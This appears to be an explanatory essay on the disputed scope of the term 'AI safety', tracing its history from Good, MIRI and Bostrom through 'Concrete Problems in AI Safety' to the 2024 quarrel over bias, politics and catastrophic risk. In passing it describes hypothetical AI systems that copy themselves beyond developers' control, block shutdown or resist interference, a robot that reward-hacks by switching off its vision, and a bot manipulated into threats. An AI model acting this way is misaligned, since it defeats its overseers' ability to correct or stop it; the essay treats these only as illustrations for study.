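# Should "AI safety" include bias, politics and commercial goals? The dispute over diluting the concept

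## Where the term "AI safety" came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The people who work in the field, fund it and criticise it disagree about which harms it should cover. Some use the term only for preventing AI from causing human extinction. Others also include self-driving cars that brake too late, hiring software that discriminates and chatbots that insult their users, and the term sometimes means little more than a company's wish to avoid bad publicity.

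An AI system might copy itself to computers its developers do not control, pursue a goal they never meant to give it, and block their attempts to shut it down. A bank's model, trained on its past lending decisions, might refuse loans to Black applicants more often than to white applicants with the same income and debts. In both cases, an AI system causes harm its makers did not intend. The bank can withdraw its model and compensate the people it turned away, while the developers of the escaped system may not get a second chance. But the loan applicants are already being harmed, whereas the size of the danger from an escaped system depends on forecasts of what such systems will be able to do.

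Some researchers and journalists think "AI safety" should not include bias, politics and commercial goals. They fear dilution, in which a term loses meaning or force because it covers too many different things. (Psychologists call the gradual widening of harm-related words concept creep.) Others answer that the narrow definition is the newer one and that it leaves out real harms. Both sides make claims about what the term meant first, so its history matters to the argument.

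That history involves several related terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, including extinction. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The escaped system is not aligned, but even a well-aligned system can do damage if its user wants it to. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems, and the loan model is a typical subject. Trust and safety is the work internet companies do on content moderation and user abuse.

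### A worry with several names

The fear of superhuman machines is older than any of these labels. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces one strand of it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

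Organised work on the problem began in 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to build advanced AI and later turned to its dangers. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience.

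The phrase "AI safety" may have come from outside both institutes. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) credit Roman Yampolskiy himself, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, with coining "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010 and shortening it to "AI Safety". They write that people had mostly spoken of "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics" until then. They allow that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and they note that a 1995 journal article had "Safe AI" in its title.

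By 2016 the two described "AI Safety" as the accepted name among top researchers, in a field of only about 100 fully committed people. They cited eleven web pages for this, including pages from Carnegie Mellon University and OpenAI. Those with a date in their address range from August 2014 to October 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the safe and beneficial development of AI as a landmark.

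Yampolskiy and Spellchecker worried most about superintelligence, and warned that once machines reach general intelligence "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns". But their timeline of AI failures includes image-tagging software that labelled Black people as gorillas and a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist". Yampolskiy, who claims to have named the field, was therefore already treating bias as part of AI safety in 2016, as a small early example of a problem he expected to grow.

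### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the term its technical content in June 2016. The paper set aside both extinction and discrimination and focused on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that can arise when people design real-world systems badly. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at the time at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and their co-authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

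They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formal measure of success that a system learns to maximise. Or the designer may know what success is but find it too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be fine and the trouble may come from the learning, because the system explores recklessly or meets conditions its training did not prepare it for. This gave five problems, and the authors illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

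- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
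- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that it might break. If the designer instead penalises any change, measured as the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the room's present state *sᵢ* and its starting state *s*₀, the robot has a reason to stop anything else, including people, from changing the room. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still, but standing still is not safe for a robot carrying a heavy box. The example doesn't involve superintelligence, but it has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip story. In both, the objective leaves something out, and the system treats whatever was left out as worthless.

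Amodei and colleagues openly distanced themselves from that story. They wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor issues for the present that would matter for future systems. In an interview that August (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said he had found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but believed that researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of system that people had already built.

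Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as "related problems", with a question and a few references for each. The paper calls this work urgent and promising but treats it as separate from its own subject. Under this division, the bank's loan model is related to AI safety but not part of it. The same is true of understanding what complicated models are doing, which may seem odd to readers who now consider interpretability central to the field.

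The definition draws a less clear line than the list. If the bank never meant to discriminate, its model's behaviour is unintended, harmful and the result of poor design, so it meets the paper's definition of an accident. Amodei reasoned in much this way when he explained to Conn what had drawn him to safety. His examples were speech recognisers that did well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but failed on accented ones, and the Google photo error that Yampolskiy had also listed. Both are failures of robustness, and both harmed people from groups that were poorly represented in the training data. A researcher in AI ethics would describe the same events as unfairness.

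*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the agenda's problems, including side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration, into small test environments. Learning agents became good at earning the visible reward but, as the designers expected, failed where that reward left out what the designers wanted.

AI safety and AI ethics were divided partly by who worked in them. Work on fairness and accountability was attracting its own researchers and institutions, such as the AI Now Institute, which opened in November 2017. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. It also records a later complaint that safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and came to prioritize preventing extinction, kept out people who did not share the movement's outlook. Later criticism, such as *Whose Safety?* (2026), describes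 an insular safety community that grew up mostly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and funding.

### The quarrel over "AI accidents"

Talking about extinction could hurt a person's social standing in those years. Conn watched the four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, where many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. They then raised control, transparency and bias, which she thought also mattered for advanced systems.

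In October 2017, Lee Sharkey's *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* proposed that the AI safety community, by which he meant people worried about existential risk, should say "AI risk" less and "AI accidents" more. He argued that "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction and let sceptics who worried about smaller failures believe they disagreed with the community about everything. Accidents could range from a self-driving car crash, a racist algorithm in the justice system or the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" to, at the far end, Bostrom's paperclip maker. An official who would risk ridicule by bringing up extinction could talk about accidents in general, which would include the largest ones by default.

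Sharkey also posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where some readers liked it and others saw problems. One commenter predicted that choosing appealing language at the expense of precision would lead to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone argues for a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim would be that accidents are bad, and the bold one would be the whole theory of runaway superintelligence. The commenter expected the community to get fewer funny looks but muddle the issues. The commenter also thought "accident" was the wrong word, because an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, and the worry about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour will be destructive.

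Another reader worried that computer science departments could relabel their existing work as safety to attract grants, as he recalled chemists doing when nanotechnology became fashionable. He added that a student who signed up for a class on AI safety would not know whether to expect robot mishaps or the alignment problem. He suggested looking into how other sciences had fared after "brand dilution". A defender of the proposal replied that, on funding, work on superhuman AI stood to gain more than it would lose from sharing a category with ordinary safety, because many people disliked such work.

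These are guesses by a few insiders and aren't evidence that relabelling took place. But they show that as early as 2017, people inside the community saw both the appeal and the drawbacks of a broad vocabulary and argued publicly about the tradeoff.

### Widening and splitting, 2018–2022

The broad use was in circulation by November 2018, when the safety engineer Peter Ladkin warned colleagues on a mailing list that "AI safety" might or might not be related to safety as engineers like them understood it. *AI and safety* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes a description of safety research that lists "undesirable model bias" among the short-term risks and the dangers of more powerful future systems among the mid-term ones.

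Other writers kept the narrow definition but illustrated it with broad examples. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field as concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, but explains it through the five problems, including the vase example. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), written from outside the field, describes AI safety as a still-young community with no independent conference, brought together by the fear that AI might outgrow human control.

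Researchers who cared mainly about extinction began to use more precise terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), distinguished "existential safety" from the safety of present-day systems. Critch and Krueger held that the AI deployments of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that solving their safety problems could help later if the solutions still worked on more powerful systems. If the solutions did not, they would create a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger also wrote that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency often involve no direct physical danger to people or property and are "thus not often considered AI safety problems", though they could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world. That remark is good evidence of ordinary usage in 2020, because they made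 it in passing and were not arguing over the term.

"Alignment" was the other alternative. According to a chronology in the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of a "value alignment problem" in November 2014, Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, and it took off in 2018 with a newsletter and an online forum that had it in their names. A participant in the thread said "alignment" was preferable because "AI safety" had come to mean other ethical and security concerns about AI. But the new word soon became less exact too. In October 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that he used "alignment" rather than "safety", but that "alignment" was also "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might soon need another word.

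### Krueger's recollection

The most direct explanation of the widening came years later from Krueger, who had since been a founding research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay written during the second Trump administration, he recalls that his community took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to legitimize its concern with extinction by broadening the name to cover things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives "Concrete Problems" as an example. He thinks this partly worked. He says "AI existential safety" then became popular as a way to fight the dilution that had seemed useful a few years before. For example, his fellow research director at the institute, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

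Some of this matches what people wrote at the time. Yampolskiy's links support the date. Sharkey openly proposed a strategy of this kind, though for a different word and two years after the adoption Krueger describes. In a passage from his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in the essay, Krueger already called "AI alignment" more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk.

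The motive behind the 2016 paper is harder to confirm. Krueger presents the wish for respectability as his own view of events, and nobody states it in the documents of 2015 and 2016. Amodei and colleagues gave their own reason, that experiments on practical problems would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks, and Amodei traced his interest to brittle speech recognisers. They could have meant this and also welcomed the respectability, since authors seldom mention such a wish in a paper.

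His account of "existential safety" doesn't quite fit the 2020 report in which he and Critch helped introduce readers to the term. They did not complain of dilution there. They called the overlap between existential safety and present-day safety and ethics problems "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to fruitful collaborations. People may already have been making the complaint in 2020 even though the report left it out, or he may have come to remember it as stronger than it was after "safety" became a political target.

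Krueger's account also depends on "AI safety" having had an earlier, purer meaning to dilute. It did within his community, where most people who used the term were thinking about extinction. But in print the term was loose almost from the start. Yampolskiy's list of failures and the cleaning robot both date from 2016, and that year's most influential definition of an accident was broad enough to cover the bank's loan model.

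## The argument that a broad definition weakens the field

The complaint about dilution reached a general audience in March 2024, when the news site Semafor published Reed Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024). Albergotti reported that the concept had grown to include human extinction, algorithmic bias and the worry that AI image generators did not show enough diversity. That last worry was in the news because Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti quoted four people who, for different reasons, thought the expansion was a mistake or a danger.

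Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AIs from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AIs lend fairly. He said it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently, and that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks."

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on existential risk, asked people to be more precise. He said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about powerful models that anyone can download should talk about those. Anyone who followed this advice strictly would also talk about extinction by name, and would have little use for the word "safety".

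Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, was the angriest of the four. He called the confusion of terms "purposeful" and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

The fourth person, whom Albergotti did not name, had attended a meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of executives, academics and others who advise the White House. The attendee worried that the wider definition groups political issues such as content moderation with non-political ones such as preventing bioweapons, so that "AI safety" could come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

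The committee's own documents support the attendee's description of where it was heading. NAIAC's (2024) agenda for its 5 March meeting lists a panel called "Scoping 'safety' in AI", with speakers from universities, journalism, industry and the former leadership of US cyber defence. In its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), which followed in May, the committee concluded that "AI safety is expansive" and covers known harms such as discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes. It warned that a narrow view would be incomplete.

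Albergotti sided with the critics, though he doesn't share Yudkowsky's fears. He regards today's AI as automation, which has always had wide social effects, and his objections were mostly practical. He and his sources made several claims about the effects of a broad definition, and other writers have added more. These claims don't depend on one another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Different problems need different methods and experts

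Someone who is good at auditing current models for bias may be no use at studying the risks of future systems. An auditor who suspects that a bank's model discriminates can collect its past decisions, match applicants by income and debts, and compare how often the model turned each group down. This takes statistics and some knowledge of lending law. A researcher who wants to know whether a future system would resist being shut down has no past cases to count, so he has to build artificial situations, look for warning signs inside the model, and reason about machines that do not exist yet.

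*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert on it and who takes part in public debate. Under a broad definition, a minister who asks for advice on "AI safety" might get a specialist in lending bias when she wanted to know about shutting down AI systems, or the reverse. A foundation might send its grant applications to the wrong reviewers.

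Still, different methods do not by themselves require different names. Medicine includes both surgeons and psychiatrists, and patients can find the right one. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, which covers the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Oxford professor Ciaran Martin listed disinformation, biased public services, cyber-attacks and biochemical weapons among the challenges AI creates. He said they "all require different solutions", but he wanted a single global community to work on them.

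Some cases belong on both sides. One of NAIAC's examples of unsafe AI is a self-driving car that does not recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. This failure is a form of bias, and it could kill someone. An engineer would repair it with the tools for robustness, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Researchers can test the premise that bias and catastrophic risk are different problems for different experts by checking whether papers on the two topics share authors, methods or references. If they share few, the premise is right. If a lot of work serves both, splitting the field would divide that work. But finding two separate literatures would not show that the shared name does any damage. It might even be evidence against the claim, because the researchers would have stayed apart despite the name. Showing damage would require finding grants, jobs or seats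 on advisory panels that went to people with the wrong training because the label was too broad.

### Contested issues draw partisan hostility onto the rest

The attendee was worried because Americans disagree along party lines about bias and content moderation, while almost everyone opposes bioweapons. If one term covers all of these, people who dislike the contested part may come to distrust the rest. Albergotti thought that lumping the issues together would expose all of them to "toxic political discourse".

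*Public facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar argument about content filters. According to the post, companies that call their filters "AI safety" damage the reputation of people who work on existential risk, because most people see such filters as censorship. Its evidence was a few tweets from the author's own timeline, picked "more-or-less randomly" from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One commenter replied that the conflict between AI safety and AI ethics was much older than the filters and would continue without them. Another pointed out that the left is also annoyed by filters, for instance when they block sex education.

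People who make the connection that the attendee feared are easy to find. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an article in a newsletter hostile to progressive politics, claims that the movement is building "the infrastructure for automated censorship", and its title denies that the movement is about runaway superintelligence. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) studies how Fox News covers AI risk and considers the network central to whether government AI policy wins approval. One newsletter and one network's coverage can show that the association exists in some places, but not how many people have absorbed it or whether it has reduced support for research on catastrophic risk.

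Solana doesn't fit this claim well. He was very hostile to diversity work, but he did not extend that hostility to preventing the end of civilisation, which he said was "obviously" different from deciding who should appear in a picture of a car mechanic. Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, thinks that the Trump administration and technology interests have used safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He adds that this was easier because racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. But he isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, and he doesn't think confusing uses of the term have done much to damage the discussion.

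Any hostility that researchers do find could also be a reaction to proposed regulation rather than to a broad definition. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay, urges safety advocates to keep quiet about unrelated politics and cites the history of climate change. Climate change affects everyone, but according to the essay it became a partisan issue anyway, partly because carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened industries that then spent decades presenting climate as a left-wing hobby, and partly because activists took up every other cause as well. Proposals to regulate technology companies already sound left-wing to many Americans. If this is right, a movement that talked only about extinction would still make enemies as soon as it asked for regulation, and a narrower definition would protect it only a little.

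An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could describe a research programme against AI-designed bioweapons to two groups, telling only the second that it belongs to a field that also works on bias and content moderation. If Republicans in the second group support the programme less, the link to contested issues is reducing support. If support is the same in both groups but drops when the researchers mention regulation, the policies are the cause. What happens to public bodies is a rougher test. If a broad definition weakens the field, politicians who attack a body for its work on bias should also damage its work on catastrophic risk, and they should leave narrower bodies alone.

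### One organisation cannot handle every harm

Albergotti compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, make sure every product was safe and reduce carbon emissions. He wrote that no agency, organisation or profession can deal with every effect of AI, and that the people who guard against nuclear war and bioweapons probably shouldn't also check whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity.

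An agency has limited staff and money, so new duties do take resources from old ones unless its budget grows. But the analogy also assumes that a broad term leads to a broad mandate, which is less obvious. Americans want workplaces without discrimination and products that don't injure people, and Congress gave those jobs to agencies other than OSHA. Governments could divide up AI in the same way and still call the whole subject "AI safety", much as people talk about "public health" without expecting a single office to inspect restaurants and test vaccines.

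But Albergotti was arguing against a real proposal. NAIAC recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body then only a few months old, treat safety as "an expansive field". It wanted the institute to write standards for simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models, and for effects on society as well as technical faults.

The committee argued from past accidents, citing the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as disasters with organisational and bureaucratic causes as well as engineering ones. An inspector who looks only at the machine will miss such causes, however large the disaster. This is a good reason for the people who test dangerous AI systems to study the companies that run them. It is a much weaker reason for them to audit hiring software, which they could leave to others without missing anything about bioweapons.

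NAIAC also cited a count in which 86% of generative AI evaluations measured what the systems could do, and the rest looked at how people interact with them or at their effects on society. If that count was right, the broad definition had not crowded out technical testing by early 2024, and social questions were the ones getting too little attention. That does not refute Albergotti, who was warning about what would happen later.

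Comparing how much bodies with broad and narrow remits produced on the most severe risks, relative to their budgets, would show whether he was right. His claim would be stronger if a body tested fewer models for dangerous abilities after it took on privacy or employment, and weaker if a broad body with separate teams did as much of this testing as a narrow one with a similar budget.

### A vague word hides disagreement among its users

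Most people would probably want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make poison from household ingredients, but they would be less likely to agree on whether it should refuse to joke about religious figures. A person who supports "AI safety" with the poison in mind may later find that she has supported a ban on the jokes. In the nineteenth century, Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract word to a box with a false bottom, because a speaker can change what is inside without the audience noticing.

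Supporters can understand "AI safety" differently without much harm while the term is only a slogan. This becomes a problem when someone has to write a policy or spend a budget, because that person then chooses the meaning, and supporters who had another one in mind have already given their approval. They may also have wasted years they could have spent arguing about the real question.

In the opening of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories say that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They also welcome cooperation for inclusive growth, sustainable development and human rights. John Tasioulas, a philosopher and director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in comments collected by the University of Oxford that the declaration had stretched "safety" from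 avoiding catastrophe and threats to life and limb to "pretty much all values under the sun".

Tasioulas did not side with Yudkowsky. He hoped that the stretching of "AI safety" amounted to an admission that the "existential risk" framing had been too restrictive and perhaps deeply misleading. His less flattering guesses were that the original framing may have been a publicity move, or that governments may have needed a politically neutral term that different factions could unite around.

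Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the opposite complaint in the same collection. He said the summit had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism", and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Tasioulas was talking about the text of the declaration and Mittelstadt about the focus of the whole event, so both may have been right. But if two experts from one university understood the summit's use of "safety" so differently, the governments that signed the declaration may not have agreed about it either.

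Vagueness can also be useful. *Conflationary Alliances*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, describes how large groups form when smaller ones rally around a word that each understands differently. Its main example is justice, which people widely want but define differently, and it suggests that "safety" may work in the same way. Members of such an alliance must keep choosing between clarifying the word and keeping the group together. Tasioulas's guess about a neutral word describes an alliance of this kind. He also thought that bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. A declaration with an exact definition might have attracted fewer signatures, although none of the Oxford commentators made that connection.

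Removing bias from the definition would not make the term clear either. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares, who works on the most extreme risks, objected to being called an "AI safety" researcher. He said people often took the label to mean that a safe but useless system would count as success, or that safety requires never taking any risk. These misunderstandings would remain even if everyone used the term only for advanced AI.

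To check this claim, a researcher could ask officials, scientists and members of the public which harms "AI safety" includes and how they think other people would answer. The claim is right if their answers differ widely and each group assumes that the others share its view. It is wrong if people can tell from context which sense a speaker means, as they can with most words that have several meanings.

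### Companies can claim safety for work that serves other ends

A company benefits when the public thinks it takes safety seriously. It also wants to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, because insults lead to lawsuits and bad press. If "AI safety" covers both insults and extinction, the company can count its spending on preventing insults as evidence that it is concerned about extinction. Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general product improvements, or inaction, as progress on safety.

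*Public facing censorship is safety theater* accuses the makers of image generators and language models of something close to this. The post argues that a company that believed an ability was dangerous would not release the model at all, because outsiders will soon build a copy without the filter. It concludes that filters protect the company from blame and do little for the public, and it asks companies to be open about it when they filter content to avoid lawsuits. A commenter disagreed about the filters and recalled that users had manipulated a Twitter bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 into making violent threats. Filtering out such threats would protect both the company and the people threatened, so a commercial motive doesn't prove that the work is useless.

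*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) treats alignment as part of the problem, which complicates the obvious remedy of reserving the word "safety" for alignment or catastrophic risk. It says that "safety" originally described critical infrastructure and defence systems, which had to be reliable, robust and operable. According to the paper, AI developers have since blurred the word with "alignment" and with limits on the spread of a model's capabilities, and this altered meaning has helped to justify military systems that fall short of established standards. A company could also claim credit for safety under a narrow definition, because a model that does what its user wants is both better aligned and a better product.

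A narrow definition could also give companies an excuse to neglect harms from existing systems. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with those harms.

The dilution argument depends on whether companies mislead people more when "AI safety" is defined broadly. Company reports could provide evidence if they list what each firm counts as safety. If the argument is right, a large share of the listed work will be work the firm would have done anyway to sell its product, and readers will be unable to separate it from the rest. Benchmarks offer another check. If scores on tests that companies call "safety" rise automatically as models become more capable, a high score is weak evidence of special effort. But if this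 happens just as often with tests of alignment as with tests of bias, the broad definition isn't the cause.

### Nelson's reply and the question of motives

Near the end of his article, Albergotti quoted Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She disputed that anyone had widened the term. In her account, academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and trust and safety teams at technology companies built on this work, which "always included a broad definition of safety". She said the UK AI Safety Institute, announced in late 2023, had tried to narrow the subject to technical problems with future advanced systems, while US policy covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. She said these issues had some support from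 both parties.

Her point about bipartisan support is relevant to the claim about hostility. The attendee's example of a political issue under the wider definition was content moderation, but that definition also covers fraud against pensioners, which politicians are unlikely to defend. A broad definition might therefore win some allies and lose others, depending on what people include in it.

Nelson is right that people were studying harmful algorithms long before the UK institute existed, but it is doubtful that this work was usually called AI safety. Yampolskiy did include biased software in a list of AI safety failures in 2016. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated fairness as a separate subject that year, and Critch and Krueger still described ordinary usage that way in 2020. Albergotti likewise wrote that until recently the people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves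 as belonging to separate fields. Nelson's own article with the philosopher Seth Lazar used the term in the narrower way only eight months earlier. They called AI safety a "young research program", distinguished it from trust and safety, and judged its technical agenda inadequate. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced systems. They would not have needed to argue for broadening the field if it had always been broad.

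Who used the term first doesn't settle what it should mean now. If a broad definition takes money from research on bioweapons, it does so whether it dates from 2010 or 2023, and a narrow definition that leaves out real harms isn't good just because a small community used it early. After the US and UK governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a matter of security, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported the worry that, depending on how leaders defined the term, bias in automated decisions could be left out altogether.

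Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were trying to broaden any word for work against extinction in order to kill that work, but the article contains no evidence for this. Solana stated much the same suspicion as fact, also without evidence. NAIAC's broad definition fits the guess poorly because it still includes nuclear and biological catastrophes, although the committee described the evidence for catastrophic risks as so far "largely speculative".

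The other side suspects that the people worried about extinction have captured the term. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published soon after the 2023 summit, discusses the proposal that "AI safety" is better understood as a community than as a concept, and that this well-funded, well-connected group increasingly sets the terms of the public debate. Krueger recalls that his own community broadened the term around 2015 to gain respectability. His account supports neither side's suspicion, and if he is right, the broadening that Yudkowsky blamed on his opponents began among people who shared his fears.

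## Philosophical arguments over how broad the definition should be

Whether "AI safety" seems to have widened depends on the starting point. Krueger starts from his own community's fear of extinction and finds that the term became broader. Nelson starts from academic research on harmful algorithms and finds that some people are trying to make it narrower. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York start from safety science, the study of how to keep engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations from hurting people. They conclude that bias and extinction are both later additions to what "safety" meant.

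### Safety before AI

In safety science, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Almost every useful machine carries some risk, so engineers ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on the industry and on what people value. Only harms to human health, property and the environment count. Health mainly means physical health, but severe psychological injury such as trauma also counts. Safety researchers also study conditions that make accidents more likely, such as a cockpit display so crowded that the pilot reacts too late.

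Fearnley and Habli start from this definition partly because AI researchers borrow many of safety science's methods. International standards for electronic systems and for cars also use it, so many companies already have to work with it, and safety scientists broadly agree on what it means. Fearnley and Habli admit that some of their colleagues define safety differently. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli adapts the definition to AI almost unchanged: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

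Engineers have sometimes set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describe an early case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of death of at most about 10⁻⁴ a year (100 deaths a year in a population of a million), because people normally accept risks of about that size in everyday life. Starr held that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no public body has made such a decision about AI, which leaves developers to make it themselves.

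Under this older definition, the bank's loan model is not unsafe, because it doesn't injure anyone or damage anything. It may still be unjust and illegal, and it may keep a family from buying a house.

### How the word spread

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the idea of concept creep in 2016, after noticing that words for harm tend to widen over time. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. People later applied the word to single acts, unintended acts and acts against equals, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the word moves down to milder cases. They also applied it to adults at work, shunning and online abuse, which he calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of case. Haslam regards creep as neither good nor bad in itself. A wider word helps people recognise suffering they used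 to overlook, but it can also make the worst cases seem more ordinary.

Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in how "safety" now covers systemic injustice, meaning harm that runs through whole communities and institutions. Their examples include software that discriminates by race or gender in decisions on loans, jobs or criminal sentences, and AI-generated propaganda that weakens trust in elections. Official bodies helped spread this usage. The UK AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of a system. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for a broad definition that would even include poor working conditions for people who help build AI.

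Vertical creep shows up mostly in mental health. Safety scientists counted trauma as a harm, but some AI researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot. In one study that Fearnley and Habli cite, more than a third of regular users of character-based chatbots ended up in a worse mental state. Other researchers want safety tests to cover offensive language, and the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that are likely to cause psychological harm.

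Fearnley and Habli think that the technology itself caused much of the broadening of "safety". A nuclear plant was a largely closed system with well-understood ways of failing, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything and adapts to each of them. This explains the new attention to emotional harm better than the attention to bias, since banks discriminated long before they had AI and safety engineers mostly left that problem to others. Some of the change must come from who was using the word and what they wanted from it. Fearnley and Habli allow for this when they call the scope of "safety" inherently political.

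### Extinction as a new kind of harm

They also classify existential risk as horizontal creep, alongside systemic injustice. If they are right, Yudkowsky's definition is narrow but not the original one. For some years the phrase "AI safety" was used mainly by people who feared human extinction, but those people had taken the word "safety" from engineers and applied it to a new subject.

An obvious objection is that extinction kills people, and death is the clearest harm to human health. Safety engineers also already distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that one person will die, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Human extinction would be the largest possible societal risk, so the word "safety" would cover it without being stretched.

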